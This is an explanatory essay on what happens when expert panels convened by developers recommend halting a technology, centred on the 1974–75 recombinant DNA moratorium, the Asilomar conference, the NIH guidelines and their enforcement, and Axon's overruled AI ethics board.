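# What happens when expert panels convened by developers recommend a halt

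## What a halt recommendation is, and who can act on it

Organisations that build or fund a new technology often ask experts to advise them on its risks, and sometimes those experts advise them to stop. In July 1974 a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences asked scientists everywhere to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which laboratories make by joining DNA from different organisms. Many scientists protested, but the pause was "universally observed", according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. In May 2022 the AI ethics board of Axon, which makes the Taser, voted 8 to 4 against a pilot of a Taser mounted on a drone or robot. Within weeks Axon announced that it would develop the weapon anyway, for use in schools, according to the Policing Project's *Report on Axon's Project ION*.

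Neither panel could compel anyone to halt. The academy's committee had no authority over other people's laboratories. Nine members of Axon's board wrote when they resigned that they had understood on joining that they were "advisory only" (Policing Project, *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members*, 2022). Formal powers therefore cannot explain why the biologists stopped and Axon went ahead. Other possible explanations include agreement among peers, fear of losing grants or of stricter outside rules, bad publicity, and the behaviour of rivals.

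A developer-convened panel is a group of experts whom the builders or funders of a technology assemble to advise them. The builder may be a firm, a research community or a state agency. A halt recommendation is the panel's advice to stop, postpone or withhold research, a product or a release. The panel is advisory if its convener can overrule it, and binding if the convener cannot, or can do so only by accepting consequences set in advance. Outside petitions and regulators' orders may have the same aim, but they raise a different problem. A developer that convenes a panel has chosen the advisers and asked for their opinion, and it usually has money or reputation at stake in the answer.

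### Suspensions and bans

People who recommend a halt often call it a moratorium. The word comes from Roman law, where it meant permission to delay paying a debt. *Moratoria for Global Governance and Contested Technology* (Herzog and Parson, 2016) defines a moratorium as a temporary or provisional prohibition of a specified activity. The activity may then be banned permanently, resumed in full, or resumed under limits. A moratorium has to be temporary, but people can easily call a prohibition temporary when it isn't.

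In *Do Research Moratoria Work?*, a 1997 paper for the US bioethics commission then considering human cloning, Cook-Deegan distinguished a true suspension from "a ban I don't want to call a ban". A true suspension lasts while somebody carries out further analysis or takes some other step. Cook-Deegan's classic example was the pause on recombinant DNA, because scientists held off while others worked out safe practices.

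American policy on fetal research shows how a moratorium can turn into a ban. In 1974 Congress barred certain experiments until a national commission had reported, and gave the commission four months to do so. The commission recommended letting most of the research continue under conditions, with an ethics board to review the exceptional cases. The board stopped operating in 1980, after its budget had gone to a new bioethics commission. Regulations still required the board's review before federal money could go to research on in vitro fertilisation, so that research could no longer be funded federally. Cook-Deegan pointed out that this result, often called a de facto moratorium, was a ban.

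The episode suggests that a halt its supporters describe as temporary should be tested by whether somebody has the job of answering the open question and whether an answer will change anything. The 1974 committee's recommendation passes this test. It asked scientists to wait until they had better evaluated the hazards or found adequate ways to contain them, and it called for an international meeting and for guidelines from the National Institutes of Health, the main US funder of medical research. Many proposals fail the test. Herzog and Parson collected eighteen proposals for a moratorium on climate engineering (deliberate large-scale modification of the climate) and found that most did not spell out what benefit the pause would bring or how. One campaign group used "moratorium" and "ban" interchangeably, and a co-author of another proposal denied that it was a moratorium proposal.

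The reason for a halt also affects who will support it. When the concern is an uncertain danger, the people doing the work may back a pause because they share the concern or because they expect worse rules from outside if they do nothing. When opponents think the activity is wrong in itself, no safety study will satisfy them, and Herzog and Parson conjecture that insiders never support such a halt. A company ethics board does not fit this scheme neatly. Its members are outsiders whom insiders have invited in, and some of their objections may be to a product's purpose, which a successful trial would not address.

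### Who convened the panel

The best-known cases differed considerably in who convened the experts and in the reach of the people who could act on their advice. These cases are often told together as stories of experts who urged restraint on their own field.

Axon's board is a simple example of a corporate panel. Axon picked the members, its management decided what to do with their advice, and a decision to stop would have covered only Axon's products.

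The recombinant DNA committee began when scientists at a 1973 conference wrote to the National Academy of Sciences to ask for one. According to Cook-Deegan, the academy sought advice from Maxine Singer, one of the letter's two drafters, and she suggested Paul Berg as chair. Berg worked on gene splicing. The scientists who requested the panel, those who sat on it and those who would have to follow its recommendation therefore belonged to the same field, and the academy lent its name and standing. No one could accept the recommendation for the whole field, so each laboratory had to decide for itself, but a pause that they all joined would reach much further than any one firm's decision.

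Government agencies form panels too. The scientists who advised against a crash programme for the hydrogen bomb in 1949 sat on a committee of the US Atomic Energy Commission, and US government advisers reviewed the two influenza papers that set off the dispute over gain-of-function research in 2011. Gain-of-function research gives an organism new or stronger abilities, and the disputed kind may make a pathogen more transmissible or more harmful. An agency can have real power over the work it funds but may have little over other work. When the US government withheld money from research on in vitro fertilisation, private clinics continued it, and Cook-Deegan concluded that by not funding the work, the government had lost the ability to control or even monitor it.

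With a state panel it can also be hard to tell who decides. In 1988 a US health official suspended funding for transplants of fetal tissue until a panel had answered ten questions. The advisory committee to the director of the National Institutes of Health accepted the panel's recommendations, but the Secretary of Health and Human Services, two levels up, then rejected the use of tissue from elective abortions. In this case the panel favoured going ahead and the politicians did not, the reverse of the usual dispute, but a panel that recommends a halt can be overruled in the same way, even after it persuades the body it reports to.

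In a famous 2019 case, OpenAI's own staff decided, without an expert panel, to hold back the full version of GPT-2, a language model. That decision is good evidence about how a firm restrains itself and what happens afterwards, but we can learn little from it about whether firms listen to advisers.

### Questions for comparing the cases

These cases differ so much that comparing them requires a common set of questions: what exactly was to stop, who decided, what the consequences of refusing would be, how long the halt lasted, and what ended it.

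Whether anyone defied a halt recommendation can depend on its exact scope. The 1974 committee's recommendation covered only particular types of experiment in molecular biology. Axon's board rejected a pilot of a drone that police would use only where it might spare an officer from firing a gun. The company then announced a larger plan, which the board had never assessed, to station drones in schools in advance, with live camera surveillance around them. Axon therefore bypassed the vote without, strictly speaking, proceeding with the rejected pilot. Wording can also be too broad. By the mid-1990s, as Cook-Deegan noted, laws against inherited genetic changes threatened a proposed technique for preventing mothers from passing mitochondrial disease to their children. Few people had that technique in mind when legislators wrote the laws.

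A halt recommendation can be enforced by anything that penalizes those who ignore it, such as lost grants, refused publication, legal liability, resignations or bad press. Herzog and Parson observe that a group that adopts a moratorium for itself often has only persuasion to work with, while an outside authority may control funding or have legal powers. A laboratory or company that complies may lose ground to a competitor that defects, meaning one that continues work others in the field have agreed to suspend. Fountain (2026), in *Gene editing scientists slowed down for safety*, described the current calls for a slowdown in AI as a problem in which nobody wants to slow down unless everybody does. Agreement among peers may reduce this risk, since a researcher who expects rivals to wait loses less by waiting, but a board inside a single firm cannot offer that assurance.

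Duration is simple to record, but the manner of ending takes more care. A halt can end by evidence, when somebody answers the question that prompted it. It can end by rule, when regulations or guidelines take its place. It can end by expiry: in 1997 several scientific societies adopted voluntary moratoria on human cloning with a term of five years. And it can end by reversal, when whoever imposed the halt simply changes course, as France did in 1995 when it resumed nuclear tests three years after announcing that it would suspend them. (Protests soon brought the French moratorium back.)

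A moratorium can end because evidence shows the work is safe or because people agree on rules for doing it, and the two are easy to confuse. In Herzog and Parson's account, scientists lifted most of the recombinant DNA moratorium in 1975 because they had agreed on safety measures, over the objections of a minority, and not because they had found the work to be safe. Most of the reassuring evidence came later and led to looser guidelines.

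### Accepted, lasting, useful

When people say that a halt "worked", they may mean that the developer agreed to it, that the developer kept to it, or that it prevented some harm. A halt can work in one of these senses but not in the others.

Axon eventually announced a pause, after the nine resignations (Government Fleet, *Axon Pauses Development of Active Shooter Response Drone*, 2022). A pause announced under pressure is weak evidence that a company has given up an idea. Chappidi and Singh (2026), in *To Build or Not to Build?*, searched a public database of AI incidents for systems that organisations had dropped, and discarded many candidates because the organisation had changed and kept the system or had brought it back. Uber suspended its self-driving cars in Tempe, Arizona, and then continued operations in Pittsburgh. Malta stopped a video surveillance programme and years later appointed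 a new board to oversee it. Practitioners surveyed for the same study often expected their organisations to return to projects they had shelved, and one thought this would take only "more time". Whether a halt looks successful can therefore depend on when someone checks.

Whether a halt prevented harm is harder still to judge, because the answer depends on what would have happened without it. The recombinant DNA pause is the best documented success by the other two measures, since researchers accepted it and kept to it until guidelines replaced it, but its record on preventing harm is much weaker. Scientists have since done millions of recombinant DNA experiments, and Herzog and Parson report no hazardous incident from any of them. Safety rules may deserve part of the credit, but there were still no accidents after the rules were relaxed, so the pause most likely averted little harm. The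 committee may still have been right to ask for it, because nobody knew in 1974 how large the risk was, and the delay was short. But researchers' compliance with a halt doesn't prove that the panel judged the danger correctly.

### The cases nobody hears about

The known cases cannot show how often developers follow advice to stop. If a company quietly follows the advice, there may be no product, announcement or news story, so such cases are easily missed and panels look weaker than they are. Panels look stronger than they are when a company quietly ignores them and the members keep silent, because the product appears and the public never learns that anyone objected. Nobody knows how many cases of either kind are missing, so the two effects cannot be assumed to cancel out.

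The literature on technological restraint has the same weakness. Matthijs Maas's Verfassungsblog essay *Paths Untaken* (2022) lists many technologies that states and firms delayed or gave up, from radiological weapons to nuclear-powered aircraft, and warns that the list is probably too short because it includes only publicly documented cases. Motives are also hard to establish, because when a government drops a project over its risks, later observers may conclude that it would never have worked anyway. AI Impacts' *Resisted technological temptations project* finds its examples by brainstorming, asking around and searching written work, which is sensible but favours cases that somebody already remembers. Herzog and Parson compared only moratoria that took effect and had an adequate literature, which leaves out every recommendation that a decision-maker rejected.

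Chappidi and Singh found different patterns of abandonment in public records and in a survey of practitioners. Their public database held 2,109 entries, of which 91 were genuine cases of abandonment. In 85% of those 91, the organisation had already deployed the system, and ethical concerns played a part in 81. The survey produced 17 cases, many of them from before deployment. Ethical concerns played a part in only 3, and data or performance problems, a shortage of resources and internal priorities were far more common. In 5 of the 17, the organisation had continued although the practitioner thought it should have stopped. The survey had only 28 eligible respondents, who volunteered through professional networks, and both sets of cases cover all kinds of abandonment, with or without a panel. Still, the survey gives reason to doubt that organisations mostly drop AI systems after release or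 mostly on ethical grounds, as the public cases suggest.

Even the well-documented Axon case has the same gap. When the nine members left Axon's board, they listed advice that the company had taken, including decisions to keep facial recognition out of its products and withdraw a tool for collecting data from social media. They also wrote that Axon had rejected their advice "on some prior occasions", but did not say which.

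## Agreement among researchers: the recombinant DNA moratorium of 1974–75

In the summer of 1971 Janet Mertz, a graduate student at Stanford University, told a class at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory about her next experiment. She worked for the biochemist Paul Berg, whose group was learning to join DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, to DNA from bacteria. Mertz planned to put the joined DNA into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut, so that the bacteria would make many copies of the virus's genes. Robert Pollack, who was teaching the class, feared that bacteria carrying a cancer gene might escape and spread among people, and he telephoned Berg to object.

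Berg was annoyed and at first saw no real danger, but most of the colleagues he then asked also disliked the experiment. He suspended the work that winter, according to Yi's *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (2025). In an old television interview that the Science History Institute replayed in its podcast, Distillations' *Science, Interrupted* (2025), Berg said he couldn't convince himself that the experiment was free of risk, and doubted that he had the right to accept the risk for the people who worked around him.

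Berg acted alone in suspending his tumour-virus work, and this did little to slow the field. In 1972 Mertz and Ronald Davis found a much simpler way to join DNA, using an enzyme that leaves the cut ends sticky. Stanley Cohen, whose laboratory was down the hall from Berg's, and Herbert Boyer of the University of California, San Francisco, soon used the enzyme to recombine plasmids, small rings of DNA that bacteria copy separately from their chromosomes. By October 1973 they and John Morrow, one of Berg's students, had got *E. coli* to copy DNA from a frog. Berg learned of the frog experiment only after they had finished it, and was upset. They had cloned a gene before his group could, and Yi argues that the suspension gave Cohen and Boyer their opening.

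Boyer announced the plasmid results in June 1973 at a Gordon Research Conference, where they alarmed some of the younger scientists. Attendees voted by a large majority to ask the National Academy of Sciences to form a study group, and by a smaller one to publish the request in *Science*. The academy turned to Berg, who gathered a few colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in April 1974. By then other laboratories were asking for Cohen's plasmid, the only one anybody knew would work. Berg later said that callers would describe "some kind of a horror experiment" without having thought about the danger.

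### What the letter asked for

*Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, the committee's appeal, appeared in *Science* on 26 July 1974, signed by Berg, Baltimore and nine colleagues. It asked scientists throughout the world to join them in "voluntarily deferring" two types of experiment.

The committee asked researchers to put off two kinds of experiment. The first was making new plasmids that might give bacteria a resistance to antibiotics, or an ability to make toxins, that those bacteria did not already have. This included new combinations of resistance to clinically useful antibiotics, unless plasmids with the same combination already existed in nature. The second was joining DNA from animal viruses to plasmids or to other DNA that copies itself, which Berg had put off in 1971. The committee did not ask researchers to put off joining DNA from animals themselves to bacterial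 DNA. But because many animal cells contain sequences in common with tumour viruses, it wanted researchers to weigh such plans carefully and not undertake them "lightly".

The request therefore allowed most recombinant DNA research to continue. Researchers could have repeated the frog experiment without delay, though only after some thought. The committee was lenient on animal DNA partly for tactical reasons. In *The Asilomar Conference*, a study for an institute concerned with risks from AI, Grace (2015) quotes David Baltimore's explanation to an earlier historian. Baltimore, one of the signatories, said that the case against these experiments was vaguer and more convoluted, and that taking a strong position on them would have made the whole statement harder to accept.

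Later accounts often make the halt sound broader than it was. The National Library of Medicine describes a moratorium on recombinant DNA research, and the host of Distillations told listeners that everyone at Asilomar had avoided such research for eight months. The committee had asked for much less and never used the word "moratorium".

The letter also set fairly loose conditions for ending the deferral. Either a better evaluation of the hazards or adequate containment would be enough. The signatories were looser still in the last paragraph, where they urged colleagues not to start the experiments until there had been "attempts" to evaluate the hazards and "some resolution of the outstanding questions". These conditions made it possible to resume the following February, when scientists had little new evidence about the hazards but several ideas about containment.

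### Who says that everyone complied

The claim that the moratorium was "universally observed" rests on few sources. Grace, who accepts it, traces it in her notes to a 1995 article by Berg and Maxine Singer and a 2004 article by Berg alone, which make the point in the same words. Berg and Singer both organised the Asilomar conference. The passages Grace quotes mention no survey of laboratories or other check, and nobody enforced the moratorium.

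The claim is still probably close to the truth. Some of the best evidence comes from James Watson, the co-discoverer of the structure of DNA, who signed the letter, soon turned against it, and later called himself a jackass for signing. He recalled being depressed around the time of Asilomar because he couldn't see when his laboratory could start its experiments. If others had been ignoring the letter, he would have had good reason to say so. Violations in this field also tended to become public. When researchers in San Francisco broke the later federal guidelines during the race to clone the insulin gene, rumours reached a reporter in 1977. Neither Grace nor Yi describes a comparable violation of the moratorium.

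But this reasoning applies only to laboratories that published their results and talked to one another. Cobb (2025) points out in *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will* that the Soviet Union had recently begun a secret biological weapons programme, and that members of its Asilomar delegation were involved in it. Cobb does not claim that Soviet scientists carried out the deferred experiments during those months, but if they had, Berg and Singer would have had no way of knowing. The evidence supports only the claim that no violation in open science has come to light, which is weaker than the usual claim.

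Many of the people who complied thought the letter was a mistake. Richard Roblin, one of the signatories, remembered that some committee members opposed any moratorium on principle because they regarded free inquiry as an absolute right. The biologist Irving Crawford saw the letter as an open invitation to bureaucrats. Bernard Davis of Harvard Medical School sent Berg a scientific objection in September 1974. He argued that bacteria in nature, including those in the gut, must be picking up foreign DNA all the time, and that any combination that helped them spread would already be common. He concluded that the new organisms should die out in competition and that only laboratory workers would risk infection. Other critics complained that the committee should have asked for a complete ban. These disputes were still unsettled when the moratorium ended, so universal agreement about the danger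 can't be why researchers waited.

### Why they waited

It helped that the scientists asking for the moratorium were giving up work of their own. The historian Sheldon Krimsky said the list of signatories read like a *Who's Who* of molecular biology, and it included the leaders of the laboratories best placed to do the deferred work. Cohen studied antibiotic resistance in plasmids, and Berg studied SV40. A competitor who put off an experiment in July 1974 could be fairly confident that Cohen and Berg were not using the time to get ahead, an assurance nobody had been able to offer Berg in 1971.

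A group promise also got around scientists' habit of readily seeing the risks in other people's experiments but not in their own. Several participants, including Berg, Watson and Singer, noticed this habit in themselves and one another. Pollack said he was free to worry about Mertz's experiment because he did not need the technique, and he thought he would probably have found a rationalisation if he had needed it. Researchers like these might well reject a rule aimed only at themselves but welcome one that also restrained other researchers.

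The field was also small. The historian Matthew Cobb told Distillations that the organisers could call on everyone to stop "because basically they knew everybody". The astronomer Martin Rees, whom Grace quotes, thinks a voluntary consensus would be far harder to reach now that the community is larger and competition is more intense, with commercial pressure adding to it. The demand for Cohen's plasmid may also have helped. Researchers who wanted to join the field had to ask for material, and its suppliers usually learned what it was for.

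Researchers also gave up little by observing the moratorium. The committee had called for an international meeting early in 1975, and it took place seven months after the letter appeared. In the meantime, researchers had plenty of other recombinant DNA work to do.

Historians often add that scientists restrained themselves to keep outsiders from imposing restrictions. There is good evidence of this motive at the Asilomar conference. Sydney Brenner, one of the organisers, repeatedly warned that doing nothing would look self-serving and lead to government interference. Alexander Capron, a lawyer who spoke at the meeting, told Michigan Public (2025) that the legal experts had warned that if researchers did not take the lead, "there would be others who would step in", with less knowledge and less sympathy for the science. There is less evidence that such fears already influenced researchers in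 July 1974, when they first had to decide whether to wait.

They had some idea where their main funder stood. On 18 July, when Berg presented the letter at a press conference, the director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH) announced that he would act promptly on its recommendations. Baltimore has estimated that the NIH then supplied more than 90% of the money for such research. The agency attached no penalty to the moratorium, but grant holders may have worried that ignoring the letter would hurt their chances of renewal. This is a guess, since none of the recollections that Grace collected mentions such a concern.

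### From a halt to graded rules

A conference on recombinant DNA opened at the Asilomar conference centre in California on 24 February 1975. *Asilomar Conference on Laboratory Precautions When Conducting Recombinant DNA Research* (Peterson, 2010) counts 153 participants, including 50 scientists from outside the United States. Sixteen journalists attended on condition that they published nothing until the conference ended. The organisers had three and a half days to find terms the field would accept for ending the moratorium.

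For much of that time the participants talked about their results. Capron stood near the only payphone between sessions and heard scientists telling colleagues at home what they had just learned and how soon they could get started. The only safety topic that excited people was Brenner's idea of breeding a strain of *E. coli* too weak to survive outside the laboratory. Cohen said that some of the talk about safer bacteria sounded like waiting for the Messiah.

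The mood changed on Wednesday evening, when the lawyers spoke. Maxine Singer and her husband Daniel, a lawyer who had organised the session, had privately urged Capron to shake the scientists up. Capron told the scientists that freedom of thought did not include freedom to injure other people, and that deciding how much risk was acceptable was an ethical judgement they were not competent to make alone. Roger Dworkin, a law professor, explained that federal law required employers to keep workplaces free from hazards, not just reasonably free. If anyone was hurt, the researcher and the university could both face a lawsuit worth millions of dollars, and a jury of non-scientists would have a large part in deciding it.

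Berg later called that evening the turning point of the meeting. Roblin recalled that some scientists were afterwards more willing to accept a little regulation, provided it came from the NIH rather than the Department of Labor. Robert Sinsheimer, another participant, agreed that the talk had worked, but was dismayed that it seemed to have worked because his colleagues worried more about paying damages than about giving somebody cancer. It is reasonable to believe that the session had a large effect, since both a supporter and a critic of the scientists' conduct agree that it mattered. It probably did more to persuade people that they needed rules than to shape the rules, because participants were already discussing low, moderate and high levels of containment before the lawyers spoke.

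The organising committee wrote its proposals overnight. The version published that June, *Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975), recommended that most of the work go ahead, with containment matched to the estimated risk. Minimal-risk experiments required only laboratory coats and a ban on eating and smoking. Low-risk work also required a ban on pipetting by mouth, and moderate-risk work required gloves, negative air pressure and weakened bacteria or plasmids. High-risk work required air locks, showers and treated waste. The committee wanted some experiments to wait until better containment was available.

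| Experiment | Letter of July 1974 | Asilomar statement of 1975 |
|---|---|---|
| Giving disease-causing bacteria new resistance to useful antibiotics | Defer | Moderate- or high-risk containment |
| Putting toxin genes into bacteria | Defer | Defer |
| Joining animal-virus DNA to plasmids | Defer | Moderate-risk containment with weakened bacteria; purified, harmless pieces exempt from the weakening |
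| Joining DNA from mammals or birds to plasmids | Weigh carefully | Moderate-risk containment with weakened bacteria |
| Joining DNA from frogs and other cold-blooded animals to plasmids | Weigh carefully | Low-risk containment with the safest bacteria available |
| Cloning DNA from highly dangerous microbes | No separate advice | Defer |

Asilomar ended the moratorium but gave stricter advice for work with mammalian DNA, and that advice depended on weakened bacteria that scientists had yet to develop and test. One participant complained that this was a moratorium with no end in sight, because it was unclear who would decide when the bacteria were safe. The halt that the letter requested lasted seven months, but some researchers waited much longer. Watson remembered the whole delay as lasting a couple of years.

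### The vote and the dissenters

The organisers expected to lose a vote, so they planned to present the document to the academy as their own report without holding one. On the last morning Brenner asked for a vote anyway, Berg agreed to a show of hands, and the proposals passed easily. An observer quoted by Krimsky saw no more than five or six hands raised against any section. Cohen voted against letting the organisers write a consensus statement after the meeting, and saw only Watson and Joshua Lederberg vote with him.

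Cohen thought the result did not reflect what people believed. He later said that those who disagreed "were afraid to say so", and that he had never before seen scientists afraid to speak their minds on a scientific matter. Boyer called the week a nightmare. It's hard to know how much weight to give these accounts, since both men disliked the outcome and Watson, for one, heckled and swore at speakers without apparent fear. But a show of hands in front of the most powerful people in a field is a poor way to discover private opinions. The organisers were also surprised by their own margin, which suggests that they had heard more dissent in the discussions than they saw in the vote.

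Other complaints are easier to assess because they concern procedure. Ephraim Anderson, a British bacteriologist, said people had voted to meet the deadline, before they knew exactly what was in the document. The organisers did edit the text after the vote, and Sinsheimer thought the final report differed from the draft in several significant respects. The working group on plasmids was angry that the strictest limits fell on its members' research and wanted its own report published in full. The organisers refused, partly because it might look like a minority report. They had told the meeting that if scientists could not agree, there was nobody else to appeal to, so they had a strong reason to make the agreement look firmer than it was.

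### Money, weapons and people left out

Asilomar has become a well-known example of a scientific community governing itself. Around the meeting's fiftieth anniversary, several historians examined it more critically. In *Taking responsibility*, Hurlbut (2025) argues that its legacy is this approach to self-regulation more than any specific rule. In *Money and murder*, Cobb (2025) described what he called the dark side of the meeting, beginning with a patent.

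Yi reconstructs the patent's history from Stanford's files. In May 1974 Niels Reimers, who ran the university's technology licensing, read a newspaper article about the frog experiment and saw commercial possibilities. Cohen hesitated but agreed, and on 24 June he signed an invention disclosure for the cloning technique. A month later his name and Boyer's appeared on the letter asking colleagues to defer experiments. Stanford filed the application in November, during the moratorium. Its attorney asked Morrow and Robert Helling, who had worked on the key experiments, to sign away any claim to be inventors, and both refused. Morrow wrote to Berg about it on 23 January 1975.

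According to Cobb, Berg was horrified. He had already told Reimers of his reservations about patenting academic work. Two weeks before the conference, Stanford officials and biochemists discussed how it would look to seek a patent while advising others to go slow. They considered dropping the application or handing it to an outside body, but the university went ahead. Berg kept quiet at Asilomar because he feared the news would wreck the discussion of safety. Most of those who voted seem to have known nothing about the application, but Reimers had written to the NIH's patent manager the previous August, and Helling asked Cohen about the patent at the conference, though Cohen would not discuss it.

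The patent eventually earned the two universities and the inventors about $255 million, according to South Seattle Emerald's *Scientists Came Together to Set Biosafety Standards at Asilomar* (2025), a summary of Cobb's essay. Before the meeting, Stanford's lawyer had given assurances that neither Cohen nor Boyer would profit personally.

The record doesn't support the claim that scientists ended the moratorium to get rich. Berg, who pushed hardest for the rules, disliked the patent, and Cohen, whose name was on it, opposed the organisers. The patent application did not breach the moratorium, because it covered experiments done before the letter. The more serious problem is that participants judged a proposal to resume research without knowing that two signatories of the original appeal had a financial interest in the technique. Cobb thinks that if this had come out, the attempt at self-regulation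 would have looked like a get-rich-quick scheme. He is probably right, and that was a reason to disclose the interest.

The organisers also kept some subjects off the programme. Baltimore announced at the opening session that the meeting would not discuss the genetic engineering of human beings or military uses of the technique. A 1972 international convention was meant to deal with biological weapons, but some of the Soviet guests were helping their government evade it. The working group on plasmids called for a treaty against military use of altered microbes, and after the conference Baltimore asked the US arms control agency whether the convention covered recombinant DNA, but the meeting itself did not discuss military uses.

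The guest list was narrow as well. The planners considered Ethan Signer, a biologist who wanted to discuss eugenics and who should control research, but did not invite him. Jonathan Beckwith, a Harvard geneticist who had warned publicly about genetic engineering in 1969, was invited only after Pollack gave up his place, and declined because he did not want to be the only person there who favoured stopping altogether. The historian Susan Wright regards such exclusions as deliberate. In an email quoted in Biosafety Now's *spineless again*, she calls the conference "an inherently political event" and says its organisers designed it to support an earlier decision that the NIH would develop voluntary controls.

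Berg and Baltimore defended the narrow agenda as the reason the meeting succeeded. They told Grace that similar attempts to reach agreement on stem cells had failed or were bound to fail because people disagreed about religion and ethics, not laboratory hazards. Their argument persuasively explains how 150 scientists reached agreement in four days. But it also supports much of the critics' case, because it implies that the method works only for dangers that researchers are willing to treat as technical.

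### If the danger had been real

Because the feared hazards turned out to be almost non-existent, many of Berg's colleagues came to think they should have known better. Berg still thought caution had been sensible. He told Grace that most of the committee had privately believed at the time that the experiments carried little or no risk, but nobody could say the risk was zero.

That recollection affects how much we can conclude from the case. The signatories were postponing experiments they expected to be able to do soon. Researchers who had found that the technique could cause epidemics would have faced a much harder choice, between their field and other people's safety, with no date for resuming work. Grace finds it unclear whether the same group could have shut the research down indefinitely. The Asilomar statement did rule out a few experiments for the time being, but she also cites the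 strong wish to avoid outside regulation and carry on with research, and the common view among participants that nobody should constrain science at all.

At an earlier Asilomar meeting, on tumour viruses, in January 1973, Francis Black of Yale's medical school said that even if five or ten people lost their lives, this "might be a small price" for the lives that cancer research would save. Black was speaking about different experiments, and he may have been right that the research would save more lives than it took. But if a respected scientist could make that argument openly, proof that the work was dangerous would not necessarily have led researchers to stop.

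The precautions might not have been enough. After Asilomar, microbiologists produced the disabled *E. coli* that the organisers had wanted, but it was less disabled than they believed. The geneticist George Church and colleagues later showed that it could survive by feeding on the contents of ordinary *E. coli* that had burst open. The episode did improve bad laboratory habits. Biochemists new to the field had been sucking cultures up by mouth and pouring them down the drain. When Berg had his staff tested around the time of the 1973 meeting, all of them had antibodies to SV40, a sign of exposure to the virus, although Yi reports no cases of illness. Pollack was right that things could escape from the test tube, though the hybrid bacteria he feared would probably have done no harm.

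Mertz is the clearest case of somebody giving up the work for good. In 1972 she used her new method to make the SV40 hybrids she had described to Pollack's class, then sterilised them instead of putting them into bacteria. She might otherwise have been the first person to clone a gene. She told an interviewer in 1977 that she had not wanted to be responsible for even a minute chance of disaster, and that society, not scientists, should decide whether a discovery benefited it. She finished her doctorate on other aspects of the virus and left for England. Cohen and Boyer cloned a gene within about a year of her decision.

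## Grant conditions and penalties: how the recombinant DNA rules were enforced

The Asilomar conference could only make recommendations, but the NIH funded most of the research and could make following them a condition of its grants. The NIH's new Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee first met in San Francisco immediately after the conference, and proposed that researchers follow the Asilomar statement until the committee had written fuller rules.

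The committee did not agree on rules until December 1975, when its members compared three drafts line by line and voted on each item. The chairman, DeWitt Stetten, telephoned the NIH's director, Donald Fredrickson, to tell him that the country had rules for recombinant DNA. In *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States*, Fredrickson writes that he later heard that Stetten came back from the call with drooping shoulders and mumbled, "He wants to have a public hearing on them." Many scientists resented the hearing. Fredrickson had been director for only a few months and had barely heard of the enzymes that made the technique possible, but he expected to have to defend the rules, perhaps in court, and wanted people to air their objections first.

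The NIH issued the guidelines on 23 June 1976. According to its announcement (NIH, 1976), they were stricter than the Asilomar statement and applied from that day to the agency's laboratories, grantees and contractors.

### What a researcher had to sign

Fredrickson stressed that the rules were guidelines and not regulations, which have more of the force of law. The NIH enforced the guidelines through its procedure for awarding grants. The NIH's *Recombinant DNA Research Guidelines Draft Environmental Impact Statement* (1976) includes a plan for that procedure by William Gartland, who ran the agency's new Office of Recombinant DNA Activities.

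Applicants had to work out how much containment their experiments needed and attach a memorandum of understanding and agreement, along with a certificate from their institution's biohazards committee (later called a biosafety committee). The scientists reviewing the application made their own estimate of the containment required, and Gartland's office had to clear the project before the NIH could fund it. Grantees who later wanted to clone different DNA under the same grant had to ask for approval again if the new work might need stricter containment. The local committee also had to renew its certificate whenever the grant came up for renewal.

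A researcher who ignored the recombinant DNA rules risked losing the grant. In his foreword to Fredrickson's memoir, LeRoy Walters, a bioethicist who served three terms on the advisory committee, lists that risk first among the reasons the arrangement worked. American biologists had few other sources of funding. *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991) explains that basic research had grown enormously since 1945 and depended on public funds. In the cases described below, though, the NIH acted only against individual researchers' grants. It never cut off a whole university's funding.

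Enforcement was weakest at detecting violations. Investigators were supposed to report their own accidents and equipment failures, and Cook-Deegan reports that Gartland's office admitted to being "desperately understaffed". The plan called for inspecting the few laboratories with the highest level of containment, and others only where the NIH saw a need.

The NIH had no authority over companies that used their own money, most laboratories abroad, or other federal agencies. The federal agencies that funded research readily agreed in the autumn of 1976 to apply the same guidelines. The NIH relied on persuasion with everyone else. It said it would ask professional societies to endorse the guidelines and journal editors to have authors describe their containment measures.

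### The insulin gene at San Francisco

Cook-Deegan counted two known violations of the guidelines, the first within a year, and a third alleged violation that turned out to be confusion over documents.

In early 1977 several groups were racing to clone the gene for insulin, including one at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), and another under Walter Gilbert at Harvard. Herbert Boyer's laboratory at UCSF had made a plasmid called pBR322, an improved vector (the piece of DNA that carries a foreign gene into a bacterium). The advisory committee, which met only every three months, approved pBR322 provisionally in January and asked for more safety data. Boyer telephoned the news from Miami to a colleague in his laboratory, who telephoned Axel Ullrich, a German researcher who had been in the United States for six months. Ullrich started cloning, apparently unaware that the NIH's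 director also had to certify the vector.

Ullrich and his colleagues already had their clones when they learned of the problem at a meeting on 4 February. They made no new ones but kept growing and examining the ones they had. On 2 March, Ullrich confirmed that one contained the rat insulin gene, the first mammalian gene to be cloned.

In mid-March William Rutter, who chaired the department, telephoned Stetten, the NIH's deputy director for science and chairman of its advisory committee. Rutter later testified that he had worded the call "to convey the fact, but not to create a need to disclose". They agreed that UCSF would destroy the clones and make no formal report. Ullrich said he destroyed them on 19 March. In April the NIH certified another plasmid, pMB9, and his group used it to clone the gene again. Rutter and Howard Goodman, who led the laboratory, announced the cloning at a press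 conference in May without mentioning the first attempt.

The university's own biosafety committee did little. Its chairman heard rumours through a technician in May, and the committee got an incomplete account in June, but it did not realise that anyone had broken the rules. Gartland's office found out on 9 September, when Nicholas Wade, a reporter for *Science*, rang to ask about the breach. Wade's article appeared at the end of the month, and a Senate subcommittee held hearings in November. UCSF and the NIH both investigated and closed the matter with "no further action".

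In October 1977 the Harvard Crimson reported the researchers' claim that they had destroyed the experiment as soon as they realised their error. But in December 1995, in a lawsuit between the University of California and the drug company Eli Lilly over the insulin patents, a federal judge found that the researchers had knowingly gone on using the uncertified plasmid. They had destroyed the bacteria but kept the purified DNA, and the sequences they published as the product of pMB9 had come from pBR322.

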